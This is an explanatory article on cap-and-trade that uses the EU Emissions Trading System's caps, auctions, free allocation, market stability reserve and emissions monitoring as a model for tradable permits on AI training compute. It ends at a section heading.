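# The EU Emissions Trading System as a model for tradable AI compute and capability permits

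## What cap-and-trade is and what training compute is

Cap-and-trade is a form of regulation that limits the total quantity of some activity, divides that total into allowances and lets holders trade them. Governments have used it mainly against air pollution, and the best-known example is the European Union Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which has limited carbon dioxide from power stations and heavy industry since 2005. Since early 2026, several writers have proposed a similar market for artificial intelligence (AI), in which developers would need permits for the computing power used for their most capable models. Joel Christoph argues in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) that computing power suits a permit system because companies already meter, log and bill for it.

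### Why a fixed total with trading costs less

A coal-fired power station sells electricity at a price that covers its fuel, wages and equipment but not the damage its smoke does to people downwind. Economists call this damage an external cost because it falls on a third party whom neither buyer nor seller has to consider. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, traces the problem to unclear property rights. If the people downwind owned the clean air, the power station would have to pay them for permission to pollute it, and the payment would give clean air a price. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that bargaining could produce such a price whichever side held the right at the start.

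Millions of people cannot bargain with every polluter, so under cap-and-trade the government creates rights to emit. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes the procedure in a guide for regulators, *Tools of the Trade* (2003). The regulator caps emissions for a period, usually a year, then divides the cap into allowances, for example of one ton each, and distributes them for free or by auction. Each plant measures and reports all its emissions, and at the end of the period it must surrender enough allowances to cover them or pay a penalty. Before then it may buy allowances from other plants or sell its own. Each plant decides how to cut its emissions, and the regulator checks only the result.

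A small example shows where the saving comes from. Two firms emit 100 units each, and the regulator caps their combined emissions at 140, so they must cut 60 units. Each further unit costs more to cut. For firm A, the cost of cutting the next unit (the marginal abatement cost) equals the number of units it has already cut, so the thirtieth unit costs about 30. Firm B's cost rises three times as fast, so its thirtieth unit costs about 90. A firm's total cost is the area under its marginal cost line, which is half the slope times the square of the number of units cut.

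Suppose the regulator gives each firm 70 allowances and forbids trading. Each firm cuts 30 units. Firm A pays 450 and firm B pays 1,350, for a total of 1,800. But firm B's last unit cost 90, while firm A could cut one more for about 30. If the regulator allows trading, firm B will buy an allowance at any price below 90, and firm A will sell one at any price above 30. They trade until the last unit costs both of them the same. At that point A's cut is three times B's, and since the two cuts must add up to 60, A cuts 45 and B cuts 15. The marginal cost is then 45 for both firms, which is also the price of an allowance.

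| | Firm A | Firm B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units cut without trading | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Cost without trading | 450 | 1,350 | 1,800 |
| Units cut with trading | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Cost of those cuts | 1,012.50 | 337.50 | 1,350 |
| Payment for 15 allowances at 45 | receives 675 | pays 675 | 0 |
| Net cost with trading | 337.50 | 1,012.50 | 1,350 |

Total emissions are 140 in both cases, but the total cost falls by a quarter and each firm is better off. The regulator does not need to know either firm's costs.

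Who gets the allowances at the start doesn't affect the total either. If the regulator gave all 140 to firm B, firm A would have to buy 55 of them for 2,475 at the market price, but A would still cut 45 units and B would still cut 15. Schmalensee and Stavins (2017), in *The design of environmental markets*, treat this as a political advantage, since a government can hand out allowances to win support without harming the environmental result. The rule holds only if trading is cheap and easy.

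Their review of seven schemes suggests that the theory works in practice, with some large exceptions. The US market for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, began in 1995. Emissions from power plants fell by 36 per cent between 1990 and 2004, although generation from coal rose by 25 per cent. Estimates of the cost saving compared with other policies range from 15 to 90 per cent, and part of the saving came from the unrelated deregulation of railroad rates. The Los Angeles scheme shows that a cap creates no real market if it is set above what firms would emit anyway, and can produce a price that nobody will tolerate if it leaves no slack. The regulator there gave out more allowances than firms needed until 2000, when an electricity crisis pushed emissions above the cap. The price of an allowance for one ton of nitrogen oxides, normally $500 to $1,000, passed $60,000, and the authorities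 suspended the scheme for the power plants concerned.

### What training compute is

The AI models discussed here are neural networks, which are large sets of numbers. In training, a computer adjusts these numbers step by step until the network predicts its training data well. Once the model is in use, each answer to a user requires further calculation, called inference. "Compute" means the computing power used for both training and inference.

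Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of these operations a machine performs per second. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format common for training. A hundred thousand H100s running at a third of that speed would need about five weeks to perform 10^26 FLOP.

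Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The definition in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* includes both the main training run and later fine-tuning. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the main public records of training compute, the largest known run produced Grok 4 and took about 5×10^26 FLOP. Training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

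Compute does not divide neatly into training and inference. Before the run that produces a named model, developers spend heavily on trial runs, on generating artificial data and on models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or $500 million out of $5 billion. The shares for two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were about 12 and 23 per cent. Three companies are a small sample, and the shares of FLOP may differ from these shares of spending because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Still, a permit that covered only the final training of released models would probably miss most of the compute used to develop them. It would also miss inference, which took roughly half of OpenAI's compute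 in 2025 (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

All this work runs on specialised chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the release price of an H100 at $34,000 and the power draw of a single AI chip at around 1,000 watts. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Because chips differ in computing power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match them; OpenAI was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A large training run needs thousands of chips linked together, so developers put them in data centres. One of these, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion and need as much electricity as the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

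### Why compute attracted regulators

Objects of that size are hard to hide, which was a large part of the early argument for regulating AI through its hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), written by 19 authors at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, set out the standard version. It started from the observation that more compute had reliably produced more capable models. The compute behind notable models had doubled about every six months and grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, so anyone who could monitor or limit large amounts of compute would have some control over the most advanced AI.

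They then argued that monitoring and limiting compute was feasible, for four reasons. Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of power. It is excludable, because the owner of a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm or dataset. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, very few firms make it. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can supply. Three companies make most of the specialised memory.

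Governments had already begun to act on this reasoning. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, a cutoff that policy writers call a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* repeated the argument almost point for point that year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also starts from this argument, but objects that existing policies assume the technical means of control exist without showing that they do.

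The main weakness of training compute as a basis for a permit market is the difficulty of measuring it. Sastry and colleagues wrote that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", but they were referring mainly to hardware. In a footnote they distinguished the capacity of a set of chips from the amount of compute used to train a particular model, and noted that methods for measuring the latter were not yet fully standardised. They also pointed out that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. They were cautious about the link to danger as well, calling training compute only a high-level proxy for what a model can do. These problems are more serious for a market than for a reporting rule, which can work with a rough number, because in a market someone gains financially from every error.

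### What a market in allowances needs

EPA has set out criteria for when cap-and-trade suits a problem, at length in *Tools of the Trade* and briefly in *When Cap and Trade Is Appropriate*. Some, such as enforceable contracts and impartial regulators, would raise few difficulties specific to AI. Five others, which the record of past schemes supports, would raise difficulties specific to AI.

1. A countable unit. Everyone must agree on what one allowance covers, and two firms that do the same thing must arrive at the same number. EPA insists on complete and accurate accounting for this reason: it gives an allowance the same value at one source as at another.

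2. A unit that stands for the harm. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same warming effect wherever it comes from, so it does no damage to the climate if one firm emits more and another less. Where this fails, trading can make things worse. Suppose that in the example above each unit from firm B did three times the harm of a unit from firm A. Equal cuts would leave a total harm of 280, and trading would raise it to 310, under the same cap and at a lower cost. For toxic emissions, where the right amount may be zero, EPA prefers direct limits on each source. Christoph concedes the difficulty for AI in four words: "Compute is not harm".

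3. A count that somebody can check. A firm that under-reports needs fewer allowances, so cheating breaks the cap and also lowers the price that honest firms get for theirs. The US sulphur dioxide scheme reached nearly full compliance with continuous monitors in the chimneys and a penalty of $2,000 for each excess ton. More than three quarters of the staff effort behind it went into measuring, processing and tracking the data.

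4. Enough traders, with different costs. If both firms in the example had the same costs, each would cut 30 units and there would be nothing to trade. If there are only a handful of firms, they may hoard allowances for fear of not finding any later, or a large one may hold them back to drive up the price. Very large numbers bring a different problem, since measuring every car, for instance, could cost too much.

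5. A border that holds. The regulator needs authority over the whole area in which the activity takes place, or the activity will move, which economists call leakage. One study that Schmalensee and Stavins cite looked at the carbon market of the north-eastern US states. It found that if the cap had really been binding, power imports from Pennsylvania into New York could have cancelled about half of the reduction.

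The rest of the comparison tests compute against these five conditions, beginning with how the EU meets them for carbon.

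## How the EU system sets its cap and how a price forms

The EU ETS now covers power stations, heavy industry, shipping and flights within Europe, which together produce about 40 per cent of the EU's emissions, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (Dwyer, 2026). One allowance covers one tonne of carbon dioxide or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. In July 2026 the European Commission estimated that 400 million allowances would bring in about €30 billion, or €75 each. Some of that value comes from the emissions that firms have to cover this year. Much of the rest comes from how scarce people expect allowances to be in the 2030s, which politicians can still change.

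### How the cap falls

From 2005 to 2012 each member state drew up its own national total, subject to the Commission's approval. Since 2013 the EU has had a single cap, which falls every year by a fixed number of allowances. EU law sets that number as a percentage, called the linear reduction factor, of the average yearly quantity of allowances for 2008–2012. Because the percentage is not taken from the previous year's cap, the cap falls in a straight line and reaches zero instead of levelling off. For the countries now in the system, the 2008–2012 average is about 1.95 billion allowances, so a factor of 4.3 per cent lowers the cap by about 84 million a year.

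| Period | Reduction factor | Yearly fall in the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | 2.2% | 43 million |
| 2024–2027 | 4.3% | 84 million |
| 2028–2030 | 4.4% | 86 million |
| 2031–2035 (proposed) | 3.7% | 72 million |
| 2036–2040 (proposed) | 1.7% | 33 million |

The cap for 2024 was 1,386 million allowances. Yearly reductions, plus a one-time cut of 27 million in 2026, bring it down to roughly 850 million in 2030. If the cap then kept falling by 86 million a year, the EU would stop issuing allowances around 2040.

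That end date is one reason the Commission proposed a reform on 17 July 2026. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) argues that a cap of zero around 2040 would go further than EU climate law requires. The legal target for 2040 is an economy-wide cut of 90 per cent from 1990 levels. With the lower factors in the table, the cap would still be about 325 million in 2040. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, expects the 10,000 industrial plants in the system to be almost fully decarbonised around 2048 instead of 2039.

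By the same rough calculation, the EU would issue about 1.3 billion more allowances by 2040 than if it extended the current rate. Dwyer quotes other estimates of the extra emissions: 1.4 billion tonnes from Michael Bloss, a Green member of the European Parliament, and 2 billion from the environmental group WWF.

### Auctions and free allowances

The EU sells about 57 per cent of the allowances at auction. Bidders state how many they want and at what price. The exchange fills the highest bids first until the allowances run out, and every winner pays the price of the lowest successful bid. The auctions raised around €43 billion in 2025, most of it for national governments. Power companies have to buy nearly all their allowances. In the early years they received them free and still raised electricity prices, because every allowance they used was one they could have sold.

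The other 43 per cent goes to industry without charge, to discourage firms from moving to countries with no carbon price. The calculation for each plant is:

free allowances = output × benchmark × adjustment factor

Output is the plant's past production, which regulators correct if the two-year average changes by more than 15 per cent. The benchmark is a number of allowances per tonne of product, equal to the average emissions of the most efficient tenth of plants making it. *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system* (López Hernández, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, lists 52 product benchmarks, plus two for heat and fuel where no product benchmark fits. The adjustment factor depends mainly on exposure to foreign competition. The most exposed sectors get 100 per cent of the benchmark and less exposed ones 30 per cent or less. The EU has begun to charge for the carbon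 in imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers and hydrogen, so a further factor reduces the free allowances for producing these goods. This factor is 97.5 per cent in 2026 and 51.5 per cent in 2030, and free allowances for these goods end in 2034 under current law.

A cement plant that makes a million tonnes a year under a benchmark of 0.7 gets 1,000,000 × 0.7 × 0.975 = 682,500 free allowances in 2026. If it emits 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement, it needs 800,000 allowances and has to buy 117,500, which cost about €8.8 million at €75 each. A cleaner plant with the same output that emits 0.65 tonnes per tonne of cement can sell 32,500. Either plant gains €75 for each tonne of emissions it avoids by making cement more cleanly. It gains less by making less cement, because a lasting fall in output also reduces its free allocation. A benchmark requires a product whose units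 are alike, so an AI regulator who wanted to copy the rule would first have to identify such a product.

The EU limits the total number of free allowances. If plants' claims exceed the limit, the EU cuts nearly all of the claims by the same percentage, which reached 22 per cent in 2020.

Governments contest these rules. In June 2026 the Commission updated the benchmarks, which lowered free allocation by more than 16 per cent on average compared with 2021 and cut the heat and fuel benchmarks by 34 per cent. Estonia, France, Germany and Spain jointly objected to the heat and fuel figures. In July the Commission proposed to give back about 80 million allowances, worth €6 billion, through those two benchmarks. The European Parliament backed the change in October by 474 votes to 82 (Votemap, *Free emission allowances for industry 2026–2030*). It still has to negotiate the final text with national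 governments. The allowances come from a buffer inside the cap, so the cap does not change, and industry gains at the expense of other users of the money.

### Why next decade's scarcity affects today's price

EU allowances do not expire, so a firm with more than it needs can save the spare ones for a later year, which is called banking.

Without banking, only this year's scarcity would matter, and any allowances left over at the end of the year would be worthless. Banking links the years together. Suppose that traders expect an allowance to cost €150 in 2035 and want a return of 8 per cent a year for holding one until then. The most they will pay in 2026 is 150 / 1.08^9, which is €75. If the price is lower, they buy and bank, and this pushes it up. If it is higher, holders sell. As long as firms are banking some allowances, the price should therefore follow a simple rule, where r is the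 yearly return and T the number of years:

price today = expected future price / (1 + r)^T

Now suppose the same traders come to think there is a 20% chance that politicians will loosen the cap, which would lower the 2035 price to €50. The expected price falls to 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 50 = €130, and today's price falls to €65, even though no plant has changed its emissions and the EU has issued no extra allowances.

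The figures for 2025 fit this account. At the end of the year, firms and traders held 1,023 million allowances beyond what they needed to cover emissions up to then, compared with a cap of about 1.3 billion for the year. Power companies held some of these to cover electricity they had sold years ahead. Even so, buyers who considered only their current needs would hardly have paid €75 per allowance.

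### From €30 to nothing

The system's first three years, 2005 to 2007, were a trial. Governments had no verified emissions data for individual plants, so they set their national totals largely from forecasts and from what the firms told them. The price climbed to about €30 by April 2006. Late that month several governments published their first verified figures, and the price fell by about half within a week. Across the system, emissions in 2005 had been about 4 per cent below the number of allowances. Some of that gap came from firms cutting emissions in response to the carbon price, but traders had bid the price up because they expected a shortage.

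Firms could not carry trial allowances over into 2008. Since they already had enough to last until the end of 2007, the price of trial allowances fell to a few cents, while contracts for allowances valid from 2008 traded at around €20. Both kinds covered one tonne of carbon dioxide and differed only in when a firm could use them.

The episode matters for AI because the forecast had been only a few per cent out. A regulator capping training compute would also start without verified figures, and its forecast would be much less certain because compute at the frontier grows fivefold each year. The regulator could easily repeat both failures of the Los Angeles scheme, where the cap was first too loose and then too tight.

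From 2008 firms could bank allowances indefinitely. This prevented another fall in the price to zero, but it also let a surplus carry over from one phase to the next. The financial crisis cut industrial output and emissions, while the supply of allowances stayed on schedule. Firms could also use cheap credits from emission-cutting projects abroad in place of allowances. By the start of 2013 they had banked 1.75 billion allowances, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026). The use of about 1.1 billion foreign credits accounted for more than half of that surplus. The price dropped from over €25 in mid-2008 to under €5 in early 2013.

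The Commission then proposed to postpone the auction of 900 million allowances for a few years. On 16 April 2013 the European Parliament rejected the plan by 334 votes to 315, and the price fell by around 40 per cent that day, to below €3. The plan would have changed only the timing of the auctions, not the total number of allowances, so its effect on supply alone does not easily explain such a large fall. Traders seem to have concluded that Parliament would not defend the price. Parliament approved a revised version of the plan a few months later.

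### The market stability reserve

To address the surplus in the long term, the EU agreed in 2015 to create the market stability reserve (MSR), which started in 2019. Each year the Commission calculates the number of allowances in circulation by taking all the allowances issued since 2008 and subtracting the emissions they had to cover, with some adjustments. That number determines how many allowances the EU will auction over the 12 months from September.

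| Allowances in circulation | What happens to the auctions |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | The EU withholds 24% of the number in circulation |
| 833 to 1,096 million | The EU withholds everything above 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | No change |
| Below 400 million | The EU adds 100 million from the reserve |

At 1,096 million allowances, the two rules for withholding give the same result, since 24 per cent of 1,096 million is 263 million and so is 1,096 million minus 833 million. At the end of 2024, 1,148 million allowances were in circulation, so the EU withheld 24 per cent, or 276 million. At the end of 2025, 1,023 million were in circulation, so the EU is withholding the excess over 833 million, or 190 million, between September 2026 and August 2027.

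The MSR works with a delay. A recession that begins in January affects the count of allowances at the end of December, and the auctions shrink only from the following September. The MSR also responds to the number of allowances rather than their price, so it can't stop a sudden jump or fall in price.

Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled any allowances in the reserve above 400 million. According to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*, it had cancelled 3.2 billion by the end of 2024, which is more than twice that year's cap.

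Because the EU can cancel allowances, a cut in emissions can reduce the total supply. Under a fixed cap, a firm that closes a coal plant frees allowances for somebody else to use, and total emissions stay the same. Under the current rules, the unused allowances add to the number in circulation. If that number is between 833 and 1,096 million, as it was at the end of 2025, the EU withholds one more allowance for every extra one in circulation. It later cancels the withheld allowances if the reserve is also above its limit. Nobody can therefore say exactly how many allowances the EU will issue in the long run.

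The 2026 reform would weaken the MSR. ICAP, an international forum of governments with carbon markets, sets out the details in *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026). From 2028 the EU would withhold 12 per cent instead of 24, which at the end-2024 level would have meant 138 million allowances instead of 276 million. The upper threshold would move to 947 million, the level at which the two withholding rules would again give the same amount. From 2029 all the thresholds would fall by 4 per cent a year to match the shrinking market.

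In a separate dispute over cancellation, the Commission proposed on 1 April 2026 to end it and keep the allowances as a buffer. In September the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, agreed on a change to the cancellation threshold (The Brussels Times, *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal*, 2026). On 20 October Parliament and Council agreed to keep cancellation but raise the threshold from 400 million to 700 million allowances (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*, 2026). Parliament approved the deal in November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions.

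According to the Commission's figures, the reserve held 400 million allowances at the start of 2026 and should take in about 247 million during the year. The EU would cancel all 247 million in January 2027 under the old limit, but none if the new limit is in force by then.

### The recovery after 2018

In 2018 the EU raised the reduction factor to 2.2 per cent starting in 2021, raised the rate at which the MSR would withhold allowances from 12 to 24 per cent, and added the cancellation rule. The price rose from about €8 at the start of that year to about €25 at the end. Expectation alone drove this increase, because the MSR did not start withholding allowances until January 2019.

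Dwyer describes a tenfold rise in the allowance price between 2017 and 2021, to more than €80. The reform was not the only cause. The EU also adopted a stricter climate target for 2030, and in 2021 expensive gas led power companies to burn more coal, which needs more allowances per unit of electricity. The price passed €100 for the first time in February 2023. In its July 2026 estimates, the Commission used a planning figure of €75 for both the sale of 400 million allowances and the 80 million it wanted to return to industry.

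### Whether the system reduced emissions

Emissions from the sectors in the system have fallen by more than half since 2005, but recessions and subsidies for wind and solar power would have reduced them anyway. To estimate the system's own effect, economists have compared the firms and sectors in it with similar ones outside it.

In *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices* (2020), Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin used emissions in unregulated sectors to estimate how emissions in regulated sectors would have developed without a carbon market. They estimate that the system saved about 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 per cent of total emissions. However, the financial crisis hit steel and cement harder than most of the economy. If the statistical method did not fully correct for that, some of the estimated saving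 was due to the recession.

Comparisons between individual plants are less open to this objection, since a small steelworks outside the system went through the same crisis as a large one inside it. *The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system on carbon emissions and economic performance* (Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans, 2023) matched regulated plants in France, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom with similar unregulated ones. It found that the system had lowered the regulated plants' emissions by about 10 per cent by 2012. It also found no significant loss of profits or jobs, using data on firms from 31 countries.

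*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin, Muûls and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of comparison for French manufacturers and found that their emissions fell by 14 to 16 per cent. The firms' output did not detectably shrink, and they did not appear to have shifted polluting production to suppliers outside the system. They had invested in equipment that used less energy.

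The percentages are not directly comparable, since Bayer and Aklin's 3.8 per cent refers to all emissions, including those the system did not cover. But all the studies find an effect in years when an allowance usually cost less than €30 and often less than €10. Bayer and Aklin argue that a low price can still change investment if firms believe the rules will become stricter. A new furnace lasts for decades, so its owner has to consider the price in 2030 as well as today's.

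Less is known about the years of high prices. According to a London School of Economics analysis cited by Dwyer, the system "contributed to" a 41 per cent reduction in industrial emissions over 2021–23, or about 800 million tonnes a year. That is far more than the earlier estimates, and it is unclear from the wording how much of the reduction the carbon price caused.

### What traders have to believe

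A government that wants a high carbon price today has to promise that allowances will be scarce in ten or fifteen years, and its successors have to keep that promise when energy is expensive and factories are closing. Firms that doubt the promise put off the investments that would make the later cap affordable, which makes politicians more likely to loosen it.

Political disputes in 2026 gave reasons to doubt the system's future. In March ten governments, including those of Italy, Hungary and Poland, called it an "existential risk" for key industries. Italy had earlier asked the EU to suspend it. Spain, the Netherlands and five others urged the Commission not to weaken it drastically. *Merz urges EU to stand firm on carbon market reforms* (Euronews, 2026) reported that in November the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, disagreed with his own economy minister and warned against weakening the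 market. He argued that businesses need predictable prices.

The effect of the Commission's proposal on the market depends on future emissions. *EU ETS review impact on the market balance* (2026), by Sandbag, a Brussels think tank that campaigns for a stricter system, tests the proposal against a scenario in which the EU cuts its emissions by 85 per cent by 2040. In that scenario, the market would be 363 million allowances short under the existing cap but would have a surplus of 736 million under the proposed one, including 400 million in the reserve. If that is right, the reform should lower today's price by replacing an expected shortage with an expected surplus. Oeko-Institut, a German research institute, had already warned in May of a possible oversupply before 2040.

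The Commission says that the slower path is more realistic and gives investors more certainty. This argument has some merit, because a cap that reaches zero in 2039 supports the price only if people believe that the EU will stop issuing allowances then. A looser cap that governments are willing to defend might support it better. But the new path's factor of 1.7 per cent after 2036 assumes that the EU can buy up to 260 million tonnes of good foreign credits, and if it can't, the factor would go back up to 2.7 per cent. The reform also extends free allocation for sectors under the import charge from 2034 to 2038, which Francesco Lombardi Stocchetti of the environmental group Bellona Foundation calls "moving the goalposts".

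A market in compute permits would have the same weakness, perhaps in a worse form. If AI companies expected their government to issue more permits as soon as a rival country pulled ahead, permits would be cheap from the first day, even if the official cap were strict.

The carbon reform is still under negotiation. Peter Liese, the MEP steering it through Parliament, published a first draft in September that would also increase free allocation. Writing for Sandbag in *EU ETS amendments*, Neder (2026) criticised the draft, arguing that the charge on imports already protects European producers. In November a leaked compromise offered industry further relief from carbon costs. On 7 December, Euronews' *EU carbon market reform survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion* (2026) reported that MEPs still disagreed about how quickly industry should pay for its emissions and whether foreign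 credits should count towards the EU's targets. EU leaders want a final agreement by the end of March 2027.

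## How the EU system measures emissions and enforces the cap

An allowance has a price only because a regulator finds out at the end of each year how many tonnes each plant emitted, and fines any plant that lacks the allowances to cover them. The EU calls this process of tracking emissions monitoring, reporting and verification (MRV). In a guide for plant operators, the European Commission (2022) describes the aim as ensuring that "a tonne emitted is a tonne reported". In 2024 the system covered 8,704 power stations and factories, 393 aircraft operators and 3,313 shipping companies, according to the European Commission's *Technical information* (2025), an annex to its yearly report on the carbon market.

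### One plant's year

A gas-fired power station of about 400 megawatts might burn 300 million cubic metres of gas a year. Before it starts up, its owner needs a permit and a monitoring plan approved by the national regulator. The plan lists every fuel the plant burns, the meter that measures each one, the source of the figures for carbon content and the post responsible for each step. It must be detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the emissions calculation. Many countries charge nothing for the permit and plan, while fees elsewhere range from about €19 in Poland to €9,300 in Northern Ireland.

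The owner can't switch to a method that gives a lower emissions figure halfway through the year without the regulator's approval. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), usually called the Monitoring and Reporting Regulation, requires that approval for a new fuel, a different accuracy class or a switch from calculation to measurement.

The plant collects data from January to December and then writes an annual emissions report. The owner hires a verifier, a private company that a national accreditation body has approved for this work. The verifier compares the report with the plan, meter records and invoices, and normally visits the site. Better Regulation's *Article 19 Uncertainty assessment*, part of the EU's separate regulation on verifiers, also requires the verifier to confirm the information behind the plant's claims about meter accuracy.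 For a plant that emits more than 500,000 tonnes a year, errors adding up to 2 per cent of the total normally count as material, and the owner has to correct them. For smaller plants the threshold is 5 per cent.

The verified report is due by 31 March. The total then goes into the Union Registry, an electronic system that works much like an online bank and holds every allowance. By 30 September the owner must surrender one allowance for each verified tonne, and the registry permanently removes those allowances from use. The owner therefore knows exactly how many allowances it needs about six months before the deadline, and can buy any it lacks. If no satisfactory report arrives by 31 March, the regulator estimates the emissions itself, deliberately on the high side, and the plant cannot transfer allowances to anyone else in the meantime.

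Anyone can look up a plant's verified emissions and the number of allowances it surrendered. By the March 2026 deadline, governments had reported verified 2025 figures for 7,064 installations, according to El Estrecho Digital's *EU ETS emissions fall by 1.3% in 2025* (2026).

### Most plants calculate their emissions

Many people imagine a sensor in each chimney. In fact, the European Commission (2025) counted only 274 installations with continuous emission monitors in 2024, or 3.2 per cent of the total, and 40 of those measured only nitrous oxide. Nearly all the others work out their emissions from fuel and material records. For fuel the formula is:

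emissions = fuel quantity × energy content × emission factor × oxidation factor

The energy content is the heat a unit of fuel releases when it burns. The emission factor is the carbon dioxide released per unit of heat. The oxidation factor is the share of the fuel's carbon that burns, which is practically all of it for gas.

For the plant above, the calculation runs as follows:

- 300 million cubic metres × 0.036 gigajoules per cubic metre = 10.8 million gigajoules, or 10,800 terajoules
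- 10,800 terajoules × 56.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule = 605,880 tonnes
- 605,880 tonnes × an oxidation factor of 1 = 605,880 tonnes

The owner needs 605,880 allowances, which cost about €45 million at €75 each.

The emission factor for natural gas follows from its chemistry. Natural gas is mostly methane, which is 75% carbon by mass. Each tonne of carbon combines with oxygen to make 3.664 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning a tonne of methane produces about 2.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide. It also releases about 50 gigajoules of heat, so methane emits about 55 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule. The standard figure for natural gas, 56.1, is slightly higher because the gas also contains heavier compounds with more carbon.

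Burning fossil fuels accounted for 82 per cent of installations' emissions in 2024. Much of the rest comes from chemical reactions in materials. For example, limestone gives off carbon dioxide when a cement kiln heats it, and the plant calculates these emissions by multiplying the tonnes of material by a factor for that reaction. Where carbon leaves the plant inside a product, as in steelmaking and chemicals, the operator can add up the carbon in everything that enters the site, subtract the carbon in everything that leaves, and multiply the difference by 3.664 to convert it to carbon dioxide.

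The US sulphur dioxide scheme, the Acid Rain Program, relied much more on chimney sensors than the EU system does. Its coal-fired plants had to sample their flue gas at least every 15 minutes and send the hourly results to the EPA each quarter. The two programmes differ mainly because sulphur dioxide is harder to predict from fuel than carbon dioxide is. One coal can contain ten times as much sulphur as another, and a scrubber can remove more than 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide, whereas almost no plants filter out their carbon dioxide.

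EU law follows the same reasoning. It requires continuous measurement of nitrous oxide from chemical plants, because the amount emitted depends on conditions inside the process. It also requires continuous measurement of carbon dioxide that a plant captures and sends elsewhere, because fuel records would no longer show how much the plant emitted.

A plant that measures its carbon dioxide emissions multiplies the concentration in the flue gas by the gas flow for each hour and adds up the hourly results. It must also calculate the year's emissions from the fuel it burned, to check the instruments.

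### How much error the rules allow

The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation sets accuracy classes, called tiers. Each tier limits the uncertainty of a figure over the whole year, from both random error and consistent bias. An uncertainty of 1.5 per cent means the true value should lie within 1.5 per cent of the stated value, with 95 per cent confidence.

| Tier | Quantity of fuel burned | Carbon dioxide from a stack monitor |
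|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.5% | ±10% |
| 2 | ±5% | ±7.5% |
| 3 | ±2.5% | ±5% |
| 4 | ±1.5% | ±2.5% |

The limits for stack monitors are looser partly because the speed of hot gas varies across a wide chimney and is hard to measure. The stack limits also apply to the emissions themselves, whereas the fuel limits apply to only one term in the formula. The energy content and the emission factor have their own tiers, ranging from table values to regular laboratory analysis.

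The required tier depends on how much a plant emits. Plants that emit more than 50,000 tonnes a year must in principle use the highest tier for their main fuels. For the gas plant, that means an uncertainty of ±1.5 per cent on the quantity of gas, or about 9,100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, worth some €680,000 against a bill of €45 million. Smaller plants can use lower tiers, which allow ±5 per cent for gas and ±7.5 per cent for coal.

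An owner can ask for a lower tier if the required one would cost too much, and the European Commission's regulation gives a formula for deciding this. Suppose a coal boiler emits 200,000 tonnes of CO2 a year, and its scales are accurate to within 2.5 per cent, while better ones would be accurate to within 1.5 per cent. The difference of one percentage point is 2,000 tonnes a year, which the rules value at a fixed €80 a tonne. If the new scales would cost less than €160,000 a year, spread over their working life, the owner has to buy them.

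Exceptions are fairly common among the largest emitters. In 2024, 97 of the 567 plants emitting more than 500,000 tonnes missed the top tier on at least one figure for a main fuel or material. Another 31 installations of various sizes could not meet even the lowest tier on at least one figure and used a fall-back method. They must show that uncertainty for the whole plant stays below 7.5, 5 or 2.5 per cent, depending on its size. These 31 emitted about 2 million tonnes in total, or 0.2 per cent of all installations' emissions.

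More than half of all installations, 4,872 of them, emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year. They are allowed to estimate their fuel use from purchase records and changes in stock. Even if each emitted 25,000 tonnes, they would account for only about 12 per cent of installations' emissions, so a regulator loses little by monitoring them less closely.

Bias matters more for the cap than random error does. If thousands of meters are each a little wrong in either direction, the errors mostly cancel out and total emissions stay close to the cap. They don't cancel if every owner can choose the lower figure. So when a stack monitor fails to record the concentration for an hour, the rules require the operator to fill the gap with the average plus twice the standard deviation. This is usually well above the true value, so a plant that lets its instruments break down ends up paying for emissions it didn't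 produce.

### Why a false figure is hard to keep up

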